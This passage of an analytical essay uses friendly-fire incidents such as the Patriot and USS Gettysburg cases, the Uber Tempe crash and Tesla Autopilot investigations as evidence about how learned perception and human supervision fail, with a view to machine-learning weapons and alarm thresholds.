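The air-defence cases involve no machine learning, but there is a good argument for treating them as evidence about it. Three of them look like distribution shift, the mismatch between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use, except that engineers set the criteria instead of the system learning them. The Patriot's criteria covered missiles from all over the world, but the Army applied them in a sky full of friendly jets returning to land. Safeguard's logic was moved from the edge of space to crowded airspace. Fogarty found that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones suited the open ocean better than the Persian Gulf.

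A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past a battery for every anti-radiation missile that an enemy fires at it. One in 100 of the aircraft has a dead transponder, and one in ten of those descends in a way that fits the criteria. The number of friendly aircraft that meet the criteria for each real missile is then

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.

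If the criteria also catch every real missile, only half of the alarms are correct. In a war with ten times as many missiles for the same number of aircraft, ten out of eleven alarms from the same criteria would be correct. A trained network with these error rates would produce the same results.

An engineer could read the Patriot's criteria and work out beforehand that a friendly aircraft with no working transponder would meet them on certain descents. To find a similar flaw in a trained network, testers would have to come across the combination of conditions that triggers it. Engineers can also narrow a written rule and trace which aircraft it no longer covers, whereas retraining a network to fix one error may change how it classifies other objects.

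Systems that don't use machine learning can also change how they label an object. The board expected the Patriot to reclassify the Tornado when the aircraft's flight path changed, which is a better reason for a new label than a change of light.

The reply is partly right. The Tornado accident is good evidence that a classifier suited to one setting can be dangerous in another, and that an army may use it there anyway. It is not evidence about the errors a learned classifier makes because its training examples were missing, mislabelled or unrepresentative.

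### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

Accidents like these still happen. Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first jet, whose two crew members ejected. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The ship's radar was from the same family as the radar on the Vincennes.

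The Navy released its investigation almost a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is a naval term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake.

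The detailed findings resemble those from both earlier accidents. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the network through which the ships and jets shared their positions had been down for about three hours that evening, and the friend-or-foe equipment had been failing for weeks. The crew wrongly believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a helicopter landing had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage, that the radar on an early-warning aircraft had malfunctioned and that the watch was changing over. The two jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and someone mistook the first for an anti-ship missile. The battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing for nearly five minutes after the first report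 of the engagement.

An identification system had failed without the people involved realising it, as with the Tornado, and a crew expecting an attack mistakenly believed it saw one, as on the Vincennes. None of the causes in the Navy's summary involves machine-learning software, although many conclusions are blacked out in the public version of the full investigation.

Two later cases are much less informative. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters, and on 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down an American F-16. These facts show who fired but not why, so they don't justify blaming AI. A faulty transponder, a missing data link, a crew's mistake or a bad classifier could each produce the same result.

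## The changing labels in the Tempe crash

The Tempe crash has a much fuller public record than the recent friendly-fire cases. Investigators used data from Uber to build a timeline of the labels the software gave Elaine Herzberg, the woman pushing the bicycle, and the paths it predicted for her before the car hit her. The timeline appears in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* and in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

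The timeline is the best-documented example of classification instability. The changing labels were dangerous because of what the rest of the software did with them, and engineers had written at least some of that software by hand, so the crash was not purely a failure of machine learning.

### From first detection to emergency

The crash happened at 9.58 p.m. on a dry, street-lit road. The car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking across the road where there was no crosswalk. She came from the car's left, so she had to pass the turning lanes and the other through lane before reaching the car's lane.

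| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (an unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Changes between static and along the left through lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
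| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths the software predicted for the pedestrian crossed the car's path. The software then planned to steer round her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency, but a built-in delay prevented braking for the next second. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

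The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking as hard as possible about two seconds before impact. The labels the software assigned before that point therefore mattered most, because the car still had time to stop.

The first change of label came when the lidar detected Herzberg, 0.4 seconds after the radar had, and the software treated her as a new object. Every label from then on came from lidar data, so only the later changes clearly show one classifier changing its label for the same object.

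### The rules for predicting a path

Three rules turned these labels into wrong predictions, as the NTSB explains.

- When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.
- An object labelled "other" had no goal, meaning no assumed destination or direction of travel. The software assumed that it would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.
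- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from measured speed, and only if it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian.

A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane did have a goal, which was to move along the lane with the traffic.

The car's sensors tracked Herzberg until the impact, and a record of her positions would have shown that she was moving sideways across the road, regardless of how the software labelled her. But each time the label changed, the software could no longer use her earlier positions to predict her path, so it relied on what objects of that kind usually do.

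The loss of her history does not explain every wrong prediction. The timeline lists only changes, so each entry holds until the next one. The label therefore stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, but both the label and the goal attached to it were wrong. From 2.5 seconds the software was using her recent positions again, yet for a full second it kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. That second included the last moment when hard braking could have stopped the car.

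*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a similar chain of events in a simulated test of the Apollo driving software. Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that took the person into account. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames, made a new plan without them, and could not avoid a collision when it detected them again. Apollo's error was a brief missed detection rather than a change of label, but in both cases later stages of the software treated a momentary gap in perception as accurate information about the road.

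### Was the classifier learned?

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what the classifier did without saying that it was machine-learned. The final report says that developing automated driving systems relies on machine learning, but its description of Uber's software does not say this of the classifier. The NTSB's account alone therefore does not establish that the crash involved a failure of learned perception.

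The missing evidence that Uber's perception system used machine learning comes from Matt Ranney, an engineer who worked on simulation at the company's self-driving unit. In his talk *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, which the technology site InfoQ published in June 2018, he described perception as "mostly learned models". Uber trained its detectors on recorded data in which people had labelled objects by drawing boxes around them. Slides for an earlier version of the talk (Ranney, 2018), dated twelve days before the crash, include updating machine-learning models as a routine step in releasing new software. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a paper on responsibility for AI systems, also states that the car used machine learning to detect and classify objects and to predict their paths.

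Ranney's account is the strongest of these because it is first-hand and nearly contemporary. It makes it very likely that the changing labels given to Herzberg came from a learned classifier, though Ranney's word "mostly" means some parts may have been hand-written. But Ranney called prediction a combination of hand-coded algorithms and learned models, and "not a pure machine learning solution by any means". The three rules that the NTSB describes look like the hand-coded part, because they are explicit design choices and Uber changed them after the crash.

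Ranney also described how Uber fixed an ordinary failure of learned perception. Its cars had been driving too close to people getting out of parked vehicles because the software detected the person but missed the open door. Engineers labelled more examples and retrained the model, without having to rewrite any rules, then replayed the same recordings to check that the car now kept its distance.

### How often labels change

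Simon Burton, a safety specialist at the engineering company Bosch, shows how unstable learned classifiers can be in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018). A network might assign an 83 per cent probability that an object in one video frame is a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it might assign 26 per cent to a pedestrian and 67 per cent to a road sign.

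Even a fairly accurate classifier can change its labels often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two possible labels and that a classifier gets each frame right with probability 0.9, independently of every other frame. The label changes if a right answer follows a wrong one or a wrong answer follows a right one, which has probability

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

At ten frames a second, three seconds contain about 30 pairs of successive frames, so the label changes about five times. The changes are just over half a second apart on average, and someone walking at a normal pace covers less than a metre in that time. Even a classifier that was right 99 per cent of the time would change its label about once every five seconds, so discarding an object's history at each change is a bad rule even for a good classifier.

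Real frames are not independent, because whatever causes one error is usually still there a tenth of a second later. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on how to argue that a car's perception is safe, gives the example of rain or snow that disturbs a series of measurements and causes a wrong estimate of an oncoming vehicle's speed. Herzberg's shape, her bicycle and the lighting also changed little from one frame to the next.

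When errors share a cause, labels change less often but stay wrong for longer. Suppose the classifier is still right 90 per cent of the time, but its errors come in runs of ten frames. On average, 100 frames then contain one run of errors, and so two label changes. The label changes about 0.6 times in three seconds instead of five, but each run of errors lasts a second.

Long errors are probably more dangerous than short ones. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

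Herzberg's labels had both faults, changing several times in about a second and never being right in 5.6 seconds. If errors in different frames had been independent and the classifier 90 per cent accurate, the chance of even ten wrong labels in a row would have been one in ten billion. Either something about the scene must have repeatedly caused errors, or the classifier was very poor at recognising people in Herzberg's situation. We can't tell which from the published timeline, because it lists the winning labels but not the scores for each possible label. "Pedestrian" may have scored a close second throughout or always been far behind.

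Some changes have no visible cause. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) reports noticeable changes in detection accuracy between consecutive frames of videos in which people and cars were hardly moving. According to *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024), developers can easily overlook such changes because the usual measures of accuracy do not capture stability over time. That paper proposes a stability score that covers the detector's confidence and each object's position, size and heading, but not changes of label. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026), a study of perception from drones, warns that a model can score well on the paper's stability measures by repeating the same wrong label.

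Engineers can write code that tolerates short lapses. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker keeps an object's history until the detector has missed the object nine times in a row. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a program for reading traffic signs that locks each sign's label and changes it only when enough evidence contradicts it. An "unknown" result can never replace a real label. Under that rule, Herzberg's label would not have alternated between "vehicle" and "other". The system might instead have kept classifying her as a vehicle and predicting that she would drive along her lane.

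Keeping a lost object for too long also causes errors. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, keeps an object for at most two consecutive detector runs after the detector loses it. Its developers found that raising this limit to five or eight made the results less accurate, because the system went on reporting objects at out-of-date positions.

### An unstable label or a bad rule?

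The crash can be read as a typical failure of a learned classifier. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, list rapid changes of label among the systematic errors of machine learning, and cite the NTSB's work on the crash. They suggest several causes, including noisy sensor data, gaps in the training examples, and distribution shift. In one of their examples, a detector trained on still images misses a car only in the second of three successive video frames. They also wrote short programs to flag suspicious outputs, such as an object that vanishes and reappears. Between 88 and 100 per cent of the programs' alarms were correct, and they caught some errors that the model had made with high confidence.

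The other reading is that the classifier was uncertain, as classifiers often are, and that badly designed rules made that uncertainty fatal. Safety engineers took this view as soon as the details became public. Peter Ladkin, writing on a system-safety mailing list, thought that any decent attempt to identify hazards would have caught both the missing category for people crossing away from a crosswalk and the restarted path predictions (in Driscoll, 2019, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*). *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on conflicting goals in automated vehicles, makes the related criticism that the car had no robust way to resolve its uncertainty, even though it could probably have slowed down safely while doing so, since there were no other cars on the road.

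Uber ran data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software, which kept an object's history when the label changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. Uber told the NTSB that this version would have predicted Herzberg's path and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But it also contained other changes, and it correctly labelled her a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact. The simulation therefore does not show that the two rule changes would have saved her with the original labels. To test that, Uber would have had to run the original sequence of labels through the new rules, and the NTSB reports no such test.

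Both readings are partly right, because the crash probably depended on both faults. If the software had steadily recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, the old rules would have allowed it to predict her crossing from her speed. The car might also have braked despite the wrong labels if the rules had kept her history and given it more weight than the usual behaviour of bicycles.

The role of the rules makes the Tempe crash more like the Patriot accidents than the usual contrast between them suggests. Uber's rules treated an object as if it had no past whenever its label changed. As with the Patriot's missile criteria, engineers had written down an assumption that was wrong for a situation they should have expected, and a colleague could have found the problem by reading the design. But nobody could have learned from the design that the classifier would label a woman pushing a bicycle at night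 as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn. Only that part of the crash provides evidence about learned perception that the Patriot accidents cannot.

Changing labels may matter more in a weapon than they did in the car. Driscoll, replying to Ladkin, asked why cars need such detailed labels, since a car mainly has to tell things it must not hit from things it can safely hit, such as plastic bags. Uber's engineers could make the car safer by making it depend less on labels. A weapon's designers can make tracking depend less on labels too, since an object's past positions are the same whatever its label. They cannot do the same for the decision to attack, because it depends on what the target is.

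### Causes outside the software

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, rather than the classifier or the rules. She failed to monitor them because her phone, on which she was streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too few measures against the complacency that develops in people who watch automation. It traced all three to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

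The NTSB addressed the labels in a separate finding that Uber did not adequately manage the foreseeable limits of its software, including the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The NTSB expected a system under development to make such errors, so it concentrated on the safeguards that should have protected people from them. That approach is sensible for a test programme, but it does not measure how much the classifier contributed to the crash.

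*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) draws on 48 public reports about the crash, including NTSB documents, Uber's safety reviews and press investigations. It sorts the sources of risk into five kinds: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to learn) and cultural. Macrae classes the loss of an object's history as "hazard masking", a technological risk in which a design feature accidentally hides a danger. The way one failure led to the next is a structural risk called a "failure cascade". The wrong labels prevented a correct prediction, which prevented early braking, and further design choices then prevented late braking.

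Macrae's evidence about Uber's organisation and culture helps explain why nobody corrected the rules. Uber had no formal safety plan and no dedicated manager for operational safety. According to press reports that Macrae cites, the company sometimes left serious near misses unreviewed for days and was hurrying to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. Some of this evidence comes from unnamed employees, and Macrae calls the framework provisional because it is based on a single accident. The study does not estimate how much each source of risk contributed.

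The NTSB found that Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and that their operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained the operators to watch for these people. Yet it tested the car on public roads with software that did not assign a goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks. The Army had likewise left a known fault in the Patriot uncorrected.

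## Tesla collisions and the problem of the inattentive supervisor

Uber trained the operators of its test cars, but Tesla sells driver assistance to the public, so the supervisor is whoever sits at the wheel. Reports on Tesla crashes often describe a perception failure, in which the software does not detect an obstacle or does not respond to it, together with a supervision failure, in which the driver does not catch the error in time.

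Crashes that require both the software and the driver to fail are weak evidence of how often either one fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software misses one crossing truck in 100 and drivers fail to correct one miss in 100. The car then hits one crossing truck in 10,000. It hits just as many if the software misses one in 1,000 but drivers fail to correct one miss in ten. The second combination is plausible because better software gives drivers less reason to watch.

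### Two crossing trucks and a barrier

Joshua Brown's car in Williston had a camera and a radar. Tesla had designed its collision warning and automatic braking to recognise slow or stopped vehicles ahead in the same lane. The car could also brake for an object it could not classify, but only if both sensors detected it. The car did not recognise the truck, but the NTSB found that the car's cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times on that trip, so the equipment could do what Tesla had designed it to do.

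Other manufacturers' cars had the same limit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, surveyed a dozen manufacturers. None said it had designed the automatic braking in its models up to 2016 for crossing traffic. On NHTSA's test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to crossing traffic.

Brown and the truck driver each had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other. Brown last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, when he set the speed to 74 mph. During the trip, Autopilot displayed seven reminders to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. The second, louder chime never sounded, so Brown must have touched the wheel after each reminder, which was all the system required.

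The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let Brown disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. The probable cause does not include the software's failure to detect the truck.

In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, when his car drove under a trailer at 69 mph. Slides from the NTSB (2022) show that he had switched Autopilot on 9.9 seconds before the crash. *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System* (Levin, 2019) reports that he apparently did not steer during the last eight seconds. Hawley's account of vigilance fading over a long, dull watch does not fit a driver who stopped steering within about two seconds. His trust in Autopilot probably came from earlier drives.

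The NTSB and Tesla explain the software's behaviour differently. According to the NTSB's slides, the sensors were unable to detect the crossing trailer, and there was enough "free space" beneath it for the car to pass. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) reports that Tesla's own analysis found that Autopilot did not treat the truck as a threat, because Tesla had designed the system for highways without crossing traffic. This five-mile stretch had about 34 intersections and private driveways. The NTSB's explanation suggests that the system did not detect the truck, but Tesla's leaves open the possibility that the software detected it and disregarded it.

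The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives almost the same probable cause as for Williston. But this time the contributing factors include Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers set such limits.

In a March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, Autopilot itself created the danger. About eight seconds before impact, a Model X was following another car at 64 mph. Two seconds later it was steering left, towards the paved triangle between the motorway and an exit ramp. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it no longer detected a car in front, so it began to accelerate towards its set speed. It hit a damaged crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, Walter Huang.

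According to the NTSB's slides, poor lane markings that the sensors could not recognise were to blame, and the system could not recognise the damaged cushion either. CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today’s ADAS Systems* (2020) reports that the car gave no collision warning and that neither the car nor Huang braked. Speeding up on a clear road is a sensible rule, but here, as in Tempe, the car applied a rule to a road it had misperceived.

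Huang knew about the fault. ABC7 News reported that the car had steered towards the same spot on earlier trips and that he had taken control to stay in his lane. This time he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* lists both Autopilot's steering and Huang's failure to respond in its probable cause.

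Mountain View is therefore the only one of these three crashes in which the NTSB included the software's behaviour in the probable cause. The software's error was not necessarily worse there. In Florida, the NTSB could begin with a truck driver's failure to give way, but in Mountain View nobody else had done anything to put the car in danger.

### The Autopilot investigation and recall

NHTSA examined far more crashes in investigation EA22-002, which it closed in April 2024. It reviewed 956 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fall into three categories.

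| Type of crash | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | 211 | The car hit something in its path, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe |
| Loss of grip | 145 | The car left the road on a wet or otherwise slippery surface |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver's steering switched off lane-keeping, but cruise control stayed on |

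The frontal collisions, 13 of them fatal, are the most relevant to perception, but most of NHTSA's measurements concern the drivers. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard was visible in 109 of these crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 with at least ten seconds, and for less than two seconds in only eight. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, although they had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged.

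NHTSA did not report how many of the 211 cars failed to detect the obstacle and how many detected it but planned the wrong response. Its figures are therefore much stronger evidence about supervision than about perception.

In the accidental overrides, by contrast, the driver apparently thought the car was still steering after it had stopped. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA analysed in detail, the crash followed within five seconds. Autopilot's design made such confusion more likely, because it resisted a driver's attempts to steer and then switched off lane-keeping. This also discouraged the small corrections that might have kept drivers in practice. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed.

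In December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla recalled every model it had equipped with Autopilot, about two million cars. The company accepted that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was meant to improve driver supervision through better warnings and less confusion about which functions were on, without changing the system's perception. NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

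Drivers of other makes have the same difficulty. In early 2024, two Ford Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cites research in which drivers learned the timing of a car's attention checks and fitted other activities in between. She also cites a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored the traffic than when they controlled it. That study is especially relevant to weapons because controllers, like Patriot crews, are trained professionals.

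### Full Self-Driving and camera-only perception

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system, also works on city streets, but the driver must still supervise it. Its perception is clearly learned. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) describes workers who label road markings and other details in videos from the cars.

Tesla has also changed the system in two ways that limit what the older crashes show. In mid-2021 it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. In early 2024 it began releasing a version of FSD that used a network trained on video for much of the driving that hand-written code had controlled, the end-to-end approach that Cummings describes.

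The rule in Brown's car that both camera and radar must detect an unclassified object cannot work in a car without radar. Investigators also cannot assume that an end-to-end system has a separate rule, like the one in the Mountain View car, for speeding up when the lane is clear. But similar crashes can happen even after the design changes. In July 2023 in Warrenton, Virginia, a 2023 Model Y on Autopilot hit the side of a truck turning across a rural highway, much as Brown's car had seven years earlier. Tesla built the Model Y after it had begun removing radar from its cars, so the cause may have been different.

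The best evidence about perception in the newer cars comes from an investigation of FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of cars under investigation at about 3.2 million and lists six more incidents for analysis.

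When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it added software to detect when the images were too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA is concerned about glare and airborne dust or similar obstructions. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine original crashes.

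The two failures in these crashes are connected, because a driver who relies on a warning has no reason to take over if none comes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) says the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they had to intervene. It also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented these crashes. The investigation was still open in August 2026, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time for some answers.

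Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reports that NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, into 58 reports of traffic violations involving FSD, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that FSD misidentified traffic lights, and others that it did not stop fully at red lights. Misidentifying a light is a failure of perception, but a car might also run a red light that it had detected correctly.

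More recent reports of deaths contain less detail. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports nearly 50 special NHTSA investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash for which Tesla's data showed that the system was on, but the company redacted the details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem. Such reports do not establish what the software detected or what the driver was doing.

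A report that the system was in use also doesn't mean that it was fully in control. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Crash statistics can also understate the system's role. The letter from Senator Markey's office criticises Tesla for attributing a crash to FSD in its safety statistics only if the system was on within the last five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla's figures would therefore leave out a crash in which FSD made a dangerous error and the driver took over six seconds before impact.

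Driver override was also central to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver had Autopilot on but was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, while reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict shows that a jury may hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when the driver was clearly careless. But the percentages are a judgement about legal responsibility, not a measure of how much a perception error contributed to the crash.

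### Drivers, Patriot operators and officers who approve targets

Drivers and military supervisors differ in how much time they have, what they can see and how they practise. The third column below describes an officer who approves targets that a decision-support system proposes.

| | Tesla driver | Patriot operator | Officer approving targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react | Usually seconds | About a minute in the Tornado accident | Set by commanders and by how soon the target may move |
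| Information | A direct view of the road | Mainly a display produced by the system itself | Images and reports, which the system may have selected |
| Result of doing nothing | The car carries on | The system fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode | No attack |
| Practice in overriding | Frequent steering and braking, but few emergencies | Exercises, though the Tornado crew had not practised recognising false alarms | Depends on training and on whether officers learn of their mistakes |

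Of these supervisors, the driver has the least time to react but usually the best information. NHTSA could judge the crashes avoidable because the hazard was in plain view, and a driver who looked up would have known that something was wrong. The Patriot crew was looking at its display, but the display wrongly labelled the Tornado a missile. A camera that checks whether operators are paying attention might have helped in Williston, but it would not have helped the Patriot crew.

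People who supervise Tesla's robotaxis remotely are in some ways more like the Patriot's operators. ArenaEV reports three collisions after remote staff intervened. In July 2025, a safety monitor in Austin asked for help, and a remote operator took control and drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. These operators were responding to requests for help, so inattention probably didn't cause the collisions. Poor information may have, but three collisions are too few to establish that.

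Inattention makes a driver fail to act, but it may lead an officer who approves targets to accept whatever the system proposes. Tesla crashes provide no direct evidence about how readily people approve a machine's proposals. The Tornado accident is closer evidence, because the Patriot crew accepted a wrong label and fired.

Practice does not guarantee that a supervisor will correct a fault. Huang had corrected the same fault at the same place before his collision. An officer who rejects a proposed target may never learn what it was, and so may get less useful practice than a driver, who quickly finds out whether a correction was right.

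### What the Tesla cases add

The best-documented Tesla crashes are awkward for the argument that road cases are the better evidence about machine-learning weapons. They mainly concern supervision, and on that subject they support much the same conclusion as the Patriot accidents, that people are bad at catching the rare errors of a machine that is usually right. The Tesla record adds measurements, such as how long hazards were visible, and shows that drivers can pass an attention check without paying attention. These details are useful for designing controls, but an argument for better training or more time to decide could rest on the Patriot accidents alone.

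Road cases can add evidence about learned perception, but the hundreds of Tesla crashes provide less of it than their number suggests. The Williston crash shows a design limit, and the Delray Beach crash has two competing explanations. The Mountain View crash is better evidence that a system can misread a badly marked road, but the published account does not separate learned perception from the rest of the software.

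The poor-visibility crashes are more useful evidence, even though NHTSA has not finished investigating them. They suggest that a camera-based system can lose track of a vehicle in front of it while its software fails to detect that the images have deteriorated. Smoke and dust are common on battlefields, so a weapon that relied on cameras could fail in the same way. A rule forbidding attacks in poor visibility would not work if the software failed to detect that visibility was poor.

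## How systems are tuned to ignore alarms or delay action

The software in Uber's test car detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg, but for the next second a rule stopped the car from braking. Uber had added the rule because it feared that the car would brake for dangers that did not exist. In 2003, American commanders made Patriot batteries wait before firing, also to guard against false alarms, and a Navy pilot died when the arrangement went wrong. Designers of any detector likewise have to choose what the system does after a detection.

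### Where to set the threshold

A detector usually produces a score, and engineers choose the decision threshold, the score at which the system acts. Lowering it causes more false alarms, and raising it causes more missed detections. A better detector can reduce both, but Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) point out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that practical constraints make perfect detection difficult. Engineers therefore have to decide which error to tolerate more of when they set the threshold.

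Signal detection theory, which grew out of work in the 1950s on signals in noisy channels, provides a rule for this. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives it by comparing the expected value of acting with that of not acting. A system should act when

p(evidence | threat) / p(evidence | no threat) > [P(no threat) / P(threat)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a threat than if there is none. On the right, the first factor grows as threats become rarer, and the second shrinks as misses become more harmful. For airport baggage screeners, the rarity of bombs raises the threshold for an alarm, but the disastrous consequences of missing one lower it. Landy adds that people seem to be poor at choosing the best threshold when the odds are so uneven.

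Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 10 are tanks. Its software reports 95 per cent of the tanks and 1 per cent of everything else, which gives

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true reports and 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones.

Only about 9 per cent of the reported objects are tanks, although the error rates look low. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, but the odds against any object being a tank are 999 to 1. Under the rule, attacking every reported object makes sense only if missing a tank is at least 999 / 95 ≈ 10.5 times as bad as attacking something else. That judgement would be very hard to defend if the other objects include buses. If the software only asks an analyst to look at a picture, a false report wastes a minute of work, and the same threshold may be reasonable.

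Raising the threshold reduces false reports but also makes the system miss more tanks. In the table, as in Landy's standard model, the scores for tanks and for other objects are assumed to follow bell curves of equal width.

| Other objects reported | Tanks found, out of 10 | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6.0 | 1 |

The last row is roughly where the rule would put the threshold if the two errors were equally costly.

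Waiting for a second look can work much better. If the system acts only on objects that the software reports twice, and the errors on the two looks are independent, it finds nine tanks and makes one false report. But the second look takes time, and it doesn't help if the cause of the first error is still there, as it probably will be when a lorry resembles a tank.

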